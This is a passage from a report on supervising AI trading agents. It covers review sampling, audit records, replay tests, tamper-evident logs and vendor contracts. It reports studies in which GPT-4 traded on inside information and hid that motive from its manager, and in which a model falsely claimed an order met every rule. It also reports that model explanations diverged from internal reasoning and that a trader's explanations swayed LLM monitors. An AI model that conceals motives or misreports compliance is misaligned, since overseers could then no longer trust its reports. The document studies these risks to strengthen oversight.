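Each review has a 1 − p chance of landing on a correct decision, so the chance that all n reviews do is (1 − p)^n. If 1% of decisions are wrong, 299 reviews give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The 50 reviews a day that the broker considered earlier would give only 39%.

Review does not have to grow in step with the number of decisions an agent makes, because a random sample of 299 works about as well for three million decisions as for 32,000. If the sample contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, but at 32,000 decisions a day that still allows up to 320 wrong ones.

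Suppose the broker's price feed is wrong for 15 minutes and affects all 1,000 decisions made in that time, or 3.1% of the day's total. A random sample of 95 of the day's decisions would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision, but if staff review the sample in the evening, the exchange will already have filled the orders.

The broker can do better with almost the same amount of work by reviewing one decision every five minutes, or 96 over the day. At least two reviews would fall within the 15 minutes. If each takes two minutes, a reviewer could find the fault within seven minutes, after about 467 decisions instead of 1,000. To find it, the reviewer needs a price from another source.

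Random review is a poor way to find rare errors. In the earlier example of identity checks, one approved applicant in 3,900 should have failed. A reviewer would need to examine about 11,700 approvals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The broker would learn more by submitting test applications that the check should reject.

### Whether reviewers notice the errors

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong decision they read. If they recognise only half, the broker has to replace p with p ÷ 2 and needs 598 reviews instead of 299.

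When reviewers miss errors, it is often because they accept a machine's answer without checking it (overreliance) or lose attention after many similar requests (approval fatigue). The FCA cautions that human oversight is "not a simple safeguard" and can weaken when reviewers have too much work, lack the right information or trust the model too readily.

Research on trading agents offers too little evidence to calculate how many bad trades an approver would stop. Ren and colleagues checked which of ten kinds of record each study keeps and found that only a handful of studies record any human intervention. Among the studies of how agents place orders, only the separated design by Gong and colleagues records the approvals that released the orders.

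Three cases from ordinary finance show how human oversight can fail, though they don't measure fatigue. Knight's staff had no usable alarm and did not act on the warning emails. Starling's staff had no figure to compare with and did not question months without a sanctions alert. Payoneer's reviewers did not have enough time and fell behind.

An approver's daily experience also encourages inattention. At 30 cases an hour, an approver reviews 210 cases in a seven-hour shift, of which about two are wrong if the error rate is 1%. Someone who approved every case without reading it would be right 99% of the time and usually wouldn't hear about the two errors until much later.

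A broker can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting wrong orders in their queue. It could add 40 over a month, with software that blocks them from reaching the exchange even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers catch 28, their catch rate is 70%. When 1% of orders are wrong, the sample they must review for a 95% chance of catching at least one error then rises from 299 orders to 427. The broker should also record how long each approval takes. A reviewer who approves 60 orders in three minutes has not read them, and the firm should reduce that person's caseload before blaming them.

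These figures would also help a British senior manager show that they took reasonable steps, and they are better evidence of this than a policy stating that a human is "in the loop".

### When the agent's explanation misleads

Reviewers often start with the agent's own account of why it acted. A 2023 experiment became the standard warning against trusting such accounts. Researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, trade shares under pressure and gave it inside information. Ren and colleagues recount that GPT-4 traded on the information in most runs and generally concealed this motive when it reported to its manager. The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced the rate of such trades to almost zero.

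GPT-4 is now long out of date, and the experiment cannot show how often a current agent would do the same. Later work supports its wider lesson about explanations. On financial classification tasks, the inputs that models said mattered did not match those that had driven their answers. In Alpha Arena, a contest in which six newer models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money, one test found that a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. A model can produce a false explanation without aiming to hide anything, but the explanation still misleads the reviewer.

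*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on pressure. It gave current models a simulated trading account with $100,000 and a set of market rules. Ordinary software blocked any order that broke a rule or that the account could not support. It rejected 8.9% of the orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Anthropic's Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Astra's low rate partly reflects caution, as it placed no orders in 42.5% of sessions.

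Models with an aggressive persona had more orders rejected than those with a conservative one. Astra's rejection rates were 14.6% and 3.2%, respectively. An instruction to maximise profit was also associated with more rejections than a neutral one, but an instruction to avoid detection had no consistent effect. The price histories differed between these versions, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of the effect of pressure.

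In an earlier run, a DeepSeek model wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding" the market's 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. A supervisor who skimmed the explanation would have seen the correct rule and a confident assurance of compliance. Ordinary software should compare the price with the limit, since the check takes one subtraction.

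There is no such simple test for insider trading. Rule 3110 requires brokers to look for suspicious trades in certain accounts, including the firm's own, and to investigate them promptly. The reviewer has to compare the time of the order with the time the news became public, and check what information the agent had received. The reviewer can use the agent's stated reason to decide where to look, but not as grounds for clearing the trade.

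### Language models as monitors

If people cannot read everything, a firm might have a second model watch the first. Luo and colleagues also tested this, using 900 invented trading records, half of which belonged to one of five patterns of market manipulation. One is spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them to mislead others. The monitor saw each record with up to four neighbours on either side and had to decide whether it was part of the pattern:

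| Monitor | F1 score | Flags that were right | Manipulated records found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.4% | 61.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude Fable | 70.0% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 59.5% | 91.7% |
| Fixed rules | 70.0% | 79.7% | 72.2% |
| Logistic regression | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that is decades old, had an advantage because it trained on 900 labelled examples from the same generator, while the language models received none. It also scored 100% on two of the five patterns, which suggests that the generator's patterns were rather regular. Real manipulators change their methods, so the gap with the language models might be smaller in practice. Still, a firm with labelled examples of past misconduct should try a simple classifier before it pays for a language model.

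The language models also relied on clues that a real market would not provide, scoring 8 to 18 percentage points higher when traders' names revealed their roles. Numerical summaries of the same records did not consistently help.

Another test resembles the work of an Approver. The monitor received 256 orders that a DeepSeek model had placed, half of which the simulator had rejected, and judged whether each was acceptable. Claude Fable wrongly approved 6% of the rejected orders when it saw only the account, the rules and the order. The rate rose to 15% when it also saw the trader's explanation. Telling the model to explicitly check the order reduced the rate to under 2%, without making it reject any good orders.

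The other three models showed no clear effect of this kind, so the result may be specific to Claude Fable. All the wrong approvals were for orders that exceeded the account's cash, holdings or borrowing limits, which ordinary software can calculate exactly. DeepSeek's Flash model approved 14% of the orders the simulator had rejected, even after seeing the rejections.

This test does not show whether an explanation affects human reviewers in the same way. But a firm loses little by showing reviewers the order and the independent records first, and the agent's explanation only after they have made an initial judgment.

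### Reviewing the exceptions

Critics of human oversight argue that people cannot keep pace with agents. They are right if people must approve every action, which would take 134 approvers, or twice as many if the agent worked twice as fast. Defenders reply that people need to see only the exceptions. FINRA's rule allows this approach, and review by exception is one of the options in the Mills Review.

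The reply is convincing only if the firm can pick exceptions well. An agent's own confidence is a poor guide. Ren and colleagues describe a test on prediction-market questions in which every model was overconfident and extra reasoning made the problem worse. If the broker's agent referred only the cases where its confidence was low, many of its mistakes would not reach a reviewer.

A separate monitor can produce more exceptions than staff can review. The logistic regression in ReguSim flagged roughly 10% of the innocent records. If 1% of the broker's 32,000 daily decisions were bad, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 3,000 false alarms and 290 correct ones. Reviewing them would take 14 full-time staff. The test included innocent records next to manipulated ones, so ordinary trading would probably cause fewer false alarms. The broker still has to measure the false-alarm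 rate on its own orders to know how many reviewers it needs.

A list of exceptions is also limited to the errors someone anticipated. The order based on a forged headline looks normal by every measure on the list. Random sampling gives reviewers some chance of seeing such errors, so the broker should continue it even if its filters seem to work well. Reviewing the 80 threshold approvals and 12 sampled decisions each hour would take about three hours of staff time, so the broker would need four reviewers to allow for breaks.

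Reviewing exceptions is affordable, and for trades that the firm can correct afterwards, the case for it is the stronger one. That case is weaker for actions that do their damage within seconds. No reviewer could have kept up with Knight's faulty program, and only an automatic limit would have stopped it in time. For large withdrawals, a person can usually give approval first, because the money may be impossible to recover and most customers can wait a few minutes.

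The arrangement is most likely to fail during a fault. If a bad price turns 1,000 orders into exceptions within 15 minutes, four reviewers would need more than eight hours to read them one by one. The software should group the orders by share and data source, so that a reviewer can make one decision about the price. Until the reviewer decides, the orders should wait and the agent should not propose more in that share. If the queue keeps growing, the firm has to slow the agent down, because reviewers asked to work faster would go back to approving orders without reading them.

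## The audit trail needed to reconstruct a decision

If the example broker asks its agent on Friday why it bought a share on Wednesday, the model writes a new explanation from the text it receives on Friday, without access to the computation behind the order. A reviewer therefore has to reconstruct the decision from records that ordinary software made on Wednesday.

### What firms already have to keep

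SEC Rule 17a-4 governs how American brokers store their records. Brokers with electronic records once had to use "write once, read many" storage, in which nobody can change or erase a record. Since January 2023, they may instead use a system that can recreate an original record after someone modifies or deletes it, according to the SEC's guide to the change. Such a system must log the date and time of each creation, change and deletion (WilmerHale, 2022), and the broker must be able to readily download a record together with its audit trail (FINRA, 2022).

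Suppose an employee tries to change the quantity in a stored order from 400 shares to 40. Write-once storage prevents the change. The newer kind of system allows it but keeps both figures and the time of the edit, so an examiner can still find the original quantity.

Ren and colleagues describe how order audit trails let a firm or its supervisor reconstruct who ordered what and when. In the EU, RTS 6 also requires firms to keep records of what their algorithms do.

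Order records come close to fully explaining a conventional algorithm's decisions because investigators can also read its code, as they did at Knight Capital. With an agent, investigators have no such code to read alongside the order records.

### The EU AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial law already requires.

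The duty does not apply yet. It starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research summary updated in October 2026. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law dated 8 July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the high-risk duties when it took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards firms would use to show compliance were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

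Even in December 2027, the logging duty may not apply directly to a trading agent, because, as Ren and colleagues point out, algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so a bank could have to log the agent that decides on loans but not the one that trades shares.

Faults in financial systems can also go unnoticed for much longer than six months. Starling's sanctions check was wrong for five and a half years before the bank noticed. A bank that kept its logs for only six months would by then have deleted more than 90% of the evidence.

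### What these records leave out

The required records would show that the example broker bought 400 shares for a certain client at 10:14, but they might not include the text the model read before it proposed the order. If the firm never recorded that text, secure storage cannot recover it. Ren and colleagues conclude that neither Rule 17a-4 nor the AI Act settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved data, memory changes and reasoning as records.

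The American customer-identification rule requires a broker to record the methods and results of its identity checks, but it does not mention the vendor's software version or threshold. A broker could therefore have a valid record that a customer was "verified" and be unable to say, a year later, whether the vendor was using a faulty version on the day of the check.

A regulated firm has to show its supervisor that it controlled the agent, and it can show very little if the only surviving account of a bad order is the agent's explanation. This weakens the case for storing as little as possible, which a firm's lawyers may prefer because opponents in a lawsuit can demand whatever records exist.

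### A record for one order

Consider again the order for 400 shares that passed every automatic check although a forged headline lay behind it. Suppose the headline, which reported that an analyst had upgraded the company, arrived on Monday. The agent saved a note about it and placed the order on Wednesday. A complete decision record might contain the following:

| Field | What the broker stores | Kind of evidence |
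|---|---|---|
| Price | $50.00 from the price feed; exchange time 10:14:02.1, arrival 10:14:02.3 | Internal record, which the exchange's data can confirm |
| News | None retrieved on Wednesday | Internal record |
| Outside check | Sanctions screening of the client at 10:14:03: "no match", highest score 41, threshold 85, vendor software 6.2, date of the newest list entry | Vendor's answer, stored by the broker |
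| Model and prompt | Model version named by the hosting company, prompt version 31, available tools and settings | Internal record that relies partly on the host's word |
| Memory | Note 5512, "outlook positive after upgrade", written on Monday at 9:44 from headline 7031 | Internal record |
| Stated reason | "The holding is below target and the outlook is positive" | The agent's own account |
| Authorization | The values compared in each of the six checks, policy version 12, token number | Internal record |
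| Human approval | Employee's name; opened 10:14:05, approved 10:14:52; what the screen showed | Internal record |
| Fill | 300 of 400 shares at $50.18 | Confirmation from the exchange |

The memory field lets the reviewer trace Wednesday's order to its source. Everything else about the order is genuine, including the price, and the agent read no news that day. Only the note in memory leads back to Monday's headline, which the reviewer can then compare with what the publisher issued.

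The broker should also store the exact text the model received, since a list of fields would lose details such as hidden characters in a headline. If a price changes during approval, the record should contain both prices and their arrival times. In this case, the first price was 50 seconds old when the employee clicked "approve", so the software has to fetch another before releasing the order.

The record of the fill has to come from outside the agent because the agent's own record of what it owns may be wrong. If it records buying 400 shares but the exchange filled only 300, its next calculation of the client's holding will be 100 shares, or about $5,000, too high. Ren and colleagues include such a discrepancy in their invented Nvidia trade, where the agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. Comparing the two daily would reveal the difference before the agent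 traded on it.

### How far to trust each field

Ren and colleagues' scheme for classifying oversight methods, FinAO (Finance Agent Oversight), ranks evidence much as an auditor would. The agent's own reasoning and stated confidence rank lowest, like a manager's unsupported assurance in an audit. Internal records, such as logs of orders and tool calls, come next. Above these are tests that rerun the decision or put the agent under stress, then inspection of the model's internal workings, and finally confirmation from an exchange, a broker or another outside party.

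Three properties determine the rank. The first is whether someone merely declared a fact, software observed it, or a reviewer inferred it. The second is whether the support is a simple observation, a check against a rule, or an experiment that changed something and measured the effect. The third is who could have altered the record. A log that the agent can rewrite counts as the agent's own account, however detailed it is.

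The agent's stated reason ranks lowest because nothing outside the model constrains it, as the earlier experiments with insider trading and false compliance claims showed. The broker should still keep it, because a reason that contradicts the stored inputs is a sign of trouble.

The ranking orders evidence by its independence from the agent, but independent evidence can still be wrong. On 3 June 2024, the consolidated feed would have confirmed a false price of $185 for Berkshire Hathaway. A vendor's "no match" can also be a false pass. External evidence is most reliable about what the external party itself did. An exchange is the right source for whether it filled an order, but a much weaker one for whether the price made sense.

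The logged model version may be wrong, because the broker normally records whatever name the hosting company returns, and hosts can be wrong about their own products. Ren and colleagues cite an audit of models from 2026 whose knowledge stopped three to six months earlier than the vendors had stated. The logged name also does not prove which copy of the model answered a particular request. Similarly, an approval shows only that an employee clicked a button. The 47 seconds between opening and approving are better evidence of attention than the click.

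### What studies of trading agents record

Research prototypes rarely keep anything like the record above. Ren and colleagues looked in each study for five elements that they consider necessary to reconstruct a decision:

- inputs with the time at which they were available
- the agent's reasoning
- a link from each order to the intent or authorization behind it
- the model version and configuration
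- any human intervention

No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. The Alpha Arena trading contest and NextFund, a platform that tracks how well agents manage portfolios, kept inputs, reasoning and links to orders. FinAbstain, a forecasting system that can decline to answer, kept inputs, reasoning and referrals to a person. The separated design by Gong and colleagues kept links to orders, approvals and the version of the policy in force.

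The agent's reasoning and confidence are the most common record in the literature and the least reliable. Records from outside parties and reruns on identical inputs are the rarest. Many studies keep no record of individual decisions, usually because they score a model's answers or simulate a whole market.

One person did the coding, often from summaries instead of full papers, and Ren and colleagues describe the results as provisional. Under the strict coding rules, a study that named its model did not get credit for recording the version unless it tied the agent's behavior to that version. A second coder might well move some studies up or down by one element, but would have to find two missing elements in one of the four best studies to overturn the main result, which seems less likely.

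The result also depends on which list is used. The survey's introduction lists different elements: inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and human intervention. Neither list names memory as a separate element, although the survey's own Nvidia example depends on a stored belief. A study could cover the five elements above and still leave a reviewer unable to explain Wednesday's order.

These are mostly academic experiments that were not designed to satisfy an examiner, so they do not show what banks keep in practice, but they do indicate that a firm cannot copy a complete record from published work. Ren and colleagues found no supervisory text that prescribes a record format for agents or explains how examiners should test an agent's account of itself.

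### Running a decision again

A reviewer can rerun a conventional program on its recorded inputs and expect the same order. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, tested whether this is also true of agents. The March version reports more than 4,700 agent runs on three kinds of invented case: compliance alerts, errors in financial data, and trades that might breach a portfolio's limits. Frontier models, the most capable at the time, reached the same decision in every run on 50% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

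That range is out of date, although Ren and colleagues still cite it. Both ends came from the portfolio task, which Khatchadourian has since dropped because its totals and labels were inconsistent. The frontier models' figures for the other two tasks range from 64% to 94%. The October version of the paper keeps 2,957 runs. Some of the remaining variation arose because the requests to Anthropic's models omitted a setting meant to reduce randomness.

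An agent can make the same decision every time and still be wrong. In a test of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, on 50 compliance alerts, its answer to each alert never changed across runs, but it matched the intended answer on only 38% of them. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts, regardless of their content.

A newer experiment looked at how agents reach their decisions. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented compliance and data cases. Of the 600 runs, 570 were usable:

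| What the runs had in common | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, exact requests and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These percentages are the average share of runs that gave the most common result, so they are not comparable with the older ones. A case in which two of three runs agree scores 67% here and zero in the earlier study. By the older measure, all three decisions matched in somewhere between 83% and 93% of cases. Current models therefore seem fairly consistent in what they decide, but much less consistent in how they reach those decisions.

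Some differences between runs are harmless, such as the wording of a message to a supervisor, but others change the evidence the agent sees. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in three runs and referred the case to a person each time. In two of the runs, its search for earlier fixes found an entry summarising 50 similar cases. In the other run, it searched for a slightly different phrase and found nothing. A reviewer who saw only the decision and the list of tools would not know that the agent had acted on different information.

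Replay is still useful if the firm is clear about what it runs again. One method stores the model's answers as well as its inputs. *The Log is the Agent*, a design from 2026, calculates a short code from each complete request and uses it to find the recorded answer. During replay, the software returns that answer instead of calling the model. This makes the result exact and tests everything around the model, such as how the software assembled the text and calculated the client's holding, but it doesn't test whether the model would make the same choice again.

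The same technique can test a repair. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that replays a past incident by taking some steps from the record and running others with new code. After adding a second price feed, the example broker could replay an old incident to see whether comparing the two feeds would have stopped the order.

Asking the model again is closer to an experiment. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, rerunning a prompt a month later is a new experiment because hosted models change. One rerun proves little, but a series can show whether an input mattered. Suppose the broker runs Wednesday's decision 20 times with Monday's note and 20 times without it. If the agent buys in 18 of the first set and 3 of the second:

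effect of the note = 18 ÷ 20 − 3 ÷ 20 = 75 percentage points

With 20 runs of each kind, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain such a gap. The broker can conclude that the note makes this purchase much more likely, but it cannot prove what happened inside the model on Wednesday. If the host has withdrawn that version, the experiment tested a different model.

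Replay also cannot show that a record is complete. Khatchadourian took the logs of 48 runs and deleted either the first tool call or all of them. The logs of repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because each had lost the same entries. A check for compulsory tools caught the deletion in only half of the logs, because the tools were optional in the other half. Comparing the logs with a separate list, made as each tool finished, caught every deletion. However, the same program produced both the log and the list, so a fault in that program could have removed an entry from both. It is safer for the broker to compare the agent's log with the records of the price vendor, the verification service and the exchange.

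### Tracing a false headline forward

On Friday the publisher confirms that it never issued Monday's headline. The reviewer now has to find every order that depended on it. If the software gave each headline, note and order a number, and recorded which of them went into the model's text each time, a program can do the search:

| Search | Result | Orders found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for which the model read headline 7031 | 5 on Monday | 5 |
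| Notes written from that headline | 2 notes | 5 |
| Orders for which the model read either note | 11 on Tuesday and Wednesday | 16 |
| Notes written during those orders | 1 weekly summary | 16 |
| Orders for which the model read the summary | 4 on Thursday | 20 |

The program repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new. A search for the headline alone would have found only 5 of the 20 orders and missed Wednesday's purchase. The broker can then withdraw the three notes so that the agent stops using them, compare its positions with the exchange's records, and decide which trades to reverse. It should keep copies of the withdrawn notes because they are now evidence.

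Without a record of the agent's memory, the reviewer can't search past the first row. The reviewer could treat every decision since Monday morning as suspect, but the agent makes about 128,000 in four days. Checking only orders in the same company's shares would narrow the search but could miss some affected decisions. If the agent had turned the headline into a general note that food producers have good prospects, it might have bought a competitor's shares as well.

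The software has to save each version of the agent's notes, the time of each change, and the inputs the model had when it wrote the new version. Keeping only the current contents of memory is not enough, because an agent that condenses its notes every week may delete the originals. The phrase "outlook positive" could then remain in a summary with no sign of its source.

Such a search finds orders for which the model's input included the false item, including some the agent would have placed anyway. FinAO's record format therefore marks whether software observed a link, the agent declared it, or someone inferred it. Software can observe that the note was in the model's input, but the claim that it caused the purchase is an inference, which the broker can test by running the decision with and without the note. This is practical for 20 orders, but for thousands the broker would have to test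 a sample and treat the rest as affected.

Decisions by teams of agents are harder to trace, because one agent may read a headline and pass its conclusion to another that never saw it. Ren and colleagues report that, in a test on failed runs by teams of agents outside finance, the best automatic method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Recording each message between agents with a link to its sources would let investigators look up much of what they would otherwise have to guess.

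No study in the survey tests whether a reviewer can later find a fault and every decision it affected. Ren and colleagues suggest planting a known fault, then measuring how many affected decisions a review finds and how many unaffected ones it wrongly flags. The example broker could do this by planting one marked headline in a copy of its system. If the review found only 5 of 20 affected orders, the broker would learn before a real incident that its memory records were inadequate.

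Ren and colleagues also propose using a language model to help with such reviews. Ordinary software would keep the records, run the replays and compare positions, and the model would only draft findings, each citing the records behind it. The model would be unable to change the records, would come from a different model family than the trading agent, and would leave the final judgment to a person. They have not built or tested this auditor, but the division of work is still sensible because a reviewer can check a cited record without trusting the model.

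### Storage, privacy and tampering

The cost of storage is a weak objection to detailed records. Suppose each decision takes five model calls with 100 kilobytes of text each:

32,000 decisions × 0.5 megabytes = 16 gigabytes a day

That is 4 terabytes over a year of 250 trading days, or 24 terabytes after six years. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, the full archive would cost the broker $600 a month, far less than employing one reviewer. Much of the text repeats, so the broker could store each headline and prompt version once and refer to it by number. Photographs and videos from identity checks take up more space, and feed contracts may limit how long the broker can keep the vendor's data.

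Duplicate systems have been a larger expense. Under the old version of Rule 17a-4, brokers typically kept one set of records for daily business and a separate, write-once set for regulators, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The rule now also allows an audit trail, which lets a broker use one set for both. A single set suits agent records because reviewers need to search them by headline, note and model version.

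Privacy is a better reason to limit what firms keep. Prompts may contain a client's holdings, income and complaints, and identity checks add passport details and an image of the client's face. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK requires firms to keep personal data no longer than necessary. A client's right to erasure doesn't apply where another law requires the firm to keep the data, but no rule clearly requires firms to keep prompts, so a firm may struggle to rely on that exception.

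The broker can reduce the conflict by storing personal details separately and putting only a reference number in the decision record. If it encrypts each client's details with a different key, it can later make one client's details unreadable by destroying that key, without affecting the rest of the archive. The broker can then no longer replay that client's decisions exactly, so it has to consider likely disputes when it sets the retention period. Staff looking for a faulty feed rarely need the client's name and should not see it by default.

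To make tampering visible, the software can chain the records together:

code of record n = hash(record n + code of record n − 1)

A hash is a short code that changes completely if any part of the text changes. If someone edits Wednesday's order on Friday, its code and all later codes no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole archive could recalculate every code, so the broker should send the day's last code to an outside party every evening. Anyone can then check the archive against a code that the broker cannot alter.

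The hash chain protects a record only after the software stores it. It can't detect a tool call missing from the agent's log or a headline that was forged before then. The software that runs the agent's tools should therefore write the entries, and the agent should have no access to the archive. Every fill the exchange reports should then match one decision record. A fill with no record means the agent, or someone using its credentials, has traded outside the system.

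## Oversight of the companies that supply data and checks

The decision record in the earlier example includes the sanctions vendor's software version and the date of its newest list entry. Vendors usually supply such details only when a contract requires it. The contract also determines whether the vendor must tell the broker about a changed threshold, how quickly it must report a fault, and how soon the broker can end the contract. According to FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), firms are reporting more cyberattacks and outages at their vendors, and one such failure could affect many brokers.

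### Choosing a supplier

Suppose the example broker wants a new vendor for identity and sanctions checks. Before signing a contract, it carries out due diligence, which means investigating the company's finances, owners, security and past failures. For a checking service, it also needs to know where the sanctions data comes from, how soon newly listed names appear in it, and what error rates the vendor has measured, and on which kinds of case.

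A trial gives better evidence about a vendor than a questionnaire does. The broker could send two vendors the same 2,000 old applications, including 100 that turned out to be fraudulent. If one vendor catches 92 of the fraudulent applications and the other catches 88, chance could easily explain the difference, and the broker can reasonably choose the one that offers better contract terms.

FINRA has seen firms ask whether a vendor's product uses generative AI. This matters because a service that has replaced its matching formula with a language model may score the same name differently on different days. A vendor can also add AI after the broker signs the contract. Some large banks read vendors' release notes to find new AI features they have not approved, according to a case study in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) by the Financial Stability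 Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

### What the contract should cover

Vendors often promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, enough time for the example broker's agent to make about 2,900 decisions. The promise does not cover accuracy, so a sanctions service could meet it while returning "no match" for every name.

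The broker therefore needs separate terms on accuracy. A sanctions vendor could promise to add each new official entry within four hours and to catch at least 95% of an agreed set of test names. A price vendor might agree to correct false prices within a set time, though data vendors often refuse to guarantee accuracy and limit what they will pay for errors. If the contract caps compensation at one year's fees of $120,000 and a false price costs the broker $2 million, the broker bears at least 94% of the loss.

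The contract should require the supplier to give notice, say 30 days, of any change to its scoring method, threshold, data source or main subcontractors. This gives the broker time to run its test names through the new version before its agent depends on it. If the catch rate falls from 95% to 90%, the number of false passes doubles.

The contract should also give the broker the right to audit the vendor, or to send an auditor, and set deadlines for reporting incidents. If a vendor reports a fault 24 hours after finding it, the agent may have made another 32,000 decisions by then. A warning within 15 minutes would limit the number to about 1,000. The full report can follow, but it has to state which answers were wrong and when the vendor sent them, so that the broker can search its decision records for the affected orders.

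### The supplier's own suppliers

An identity vendor may buy address records from a credit bureau, license face-matching software from another company and run everything on a rented cloud service. A fault at any of these suppliers can affect a broker that uses the vendor, even though the broker has no contract with them.

FINRA describes firms that keep one inventory of the services, hardware and software their vendors provide, including version numbers, and another of the data each vendor holds. Some also assess "fourth parties", the vendors' own suppliers. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, lists further dependencies for an agent, such as the model provider, the software that coordinates the agent's steps, and the connectors to its tools. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* proposes an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's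 components, dependencies and data sources.

The inventory is most useful if a program can search it. When a face-matching company announces a fault, the broker should be able to find every service that uses the company's software and every agent that calls those services. This requires vendors to name their subcontractors and report changes. The broker should trace each piece of data to its original source, but it does not need to trace the cloud provider's electricity supply.

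### When the user is an agent

The checks on a vendor's finances and ownership stay much the same when an agent replaces an employee. Other steps change because the agent works faster, reads whatever text the service returns, and does not pick up the phone when an answer looks odd:

| Step | When an employee uses the service | When an agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| License | Covers prices shown on a screen | May have to cover use by software and storage in the agent's notes |
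| Capacity | A few dozen checks an hour | Bursts of thousands, so the contract needs an agreed rate |
| Change notice | The employee reads an email and adapts | Staff test the agent with the new version before it goes live |
| Incident report | The employee may notice the fault and call the vendor | Software receives the warning and blocks actions that need the service |
| Substitute | The employee logs in to another service | Software switches to a connection that staff have already tested |
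| Exit | The firm closes the employee's login | The firm also revokes keys, removes the tool and searches the agent's notes |

Small changes in wording can matter too. If a vendor replaces "no match" with "no exact match found", an employee might look for near matches, while an agent might treat the two phrases as equivalent. A fixed code for each result avoids this problem.

Each tool also comes with a description of when and how the model should use it, which the vendor often writes. If the vendor edits a description, it changes part of the text that guides the broker's agent, even if the checking service stays the same. The broker should store an approved copy of each description and have its software reject any other version until staff have reviewed it.

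An agent can also make an outage worse by retrying failed requests. If 600 decisions an hour need a sanctions check and the agent retries each failed request ten times, the vendor receives 6,600 requests an hour while it is trying to recover. JPMorgan Chase suggests that firms assess whether an agent recognizes a degraded service, avoids repeated attempts and hands the work to a person or another process. The software that connects the agent to the service should also cap retries.

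### A tested substitute and a way out

A backup vendor named in a plan is of little use if nobody has connected it. Connecting it may require new credentials, a different data format and new thresholds, because a score of 80 from one vendor may correspond to 65 from another.

The broker can test a substitute vendor in daily use. If the agent requests 1,000 sanctions checks a day, the software could send 50 of them to both vendors and refer any disagreement to a person. Several times a year, the broker could run entirely on the backup for a morning to test whether it can handle the full load. The contract should reserve that capacity, because if the main vendor fails, its other customers may switch to the same backup.

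The FSB accepts a manual process as an alternative for some services. As the earlier staffing figures show, this would help little with an agent that makes 4,000 decisions an hour. The broker would have to decide beforehand which work to continue by hand, such as urgent withdrawals, and which to postpone, such as rebalancing.

A contract should let the broker end it after repeated errors, serious unreported changes or a supervisor's order, and require the vendor to keep the service running for a transition period. It should also let the broker keep the vendor's past answers in its decision records. Otherwise, a general duty to delete the vendor's data when the contract ends could conflict with record-keeping law or prevent a later investigation.

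FINRA has seen firms set procedures for returning or destroying their data when a vendor's contract ends, and revoke the vendor's access to their systems. The example broker must also find any notes in which its agent relied on the old vendor. A note that a customer was "cleared" should no longer count once the broker can't ask the vendor to repeat the check.

### What the rules require of firms

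A broker's supervision duties extend to outsourced work, as FINRA reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 21-29 in 2021. Neither the notice nor FINRA's annual report adds a legal duty, so a broker that keeps no list of its vendors' own suppliers ("fourth parties") has not automatically broken a rule. Without that list, however, it may struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable.

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance for American banks on third-party relationships in June 2023. It divides the relationship into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. The agencies expect more thorough work for critical activities and ask banks to consider how a supplier manages its subcontractors. The guidance does not have the force of law and applies to banks, so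 the example broker can use its method but has no duty to follow it.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding since January 2025. Its definition of technology services includes data services, so it can cover a price feed or an automated identity check. Firms must keep a register of their contracts for these services. Every contract must describe the service and the expected service level, state where the supplier processes data, and set out termination rights.

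When a service supports a critical or important function, DORA also requires the contract to include precise performance targets, notice of developments that could affect the service, rights of access, inspection and audit, and a transition period on exit. The firm must have an exit plan and test it. These duties match most of the steps above, but DORA concentrates on keeping services secure and running, so a firm that meets them may still not have measured how often its sanctions check misses a listed person.

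British firms have their own outsourcing rules. The UK's separate regime for critical third parties places duties directly on suppliers that the Treasury designates.

### Suppliers under direct supervision

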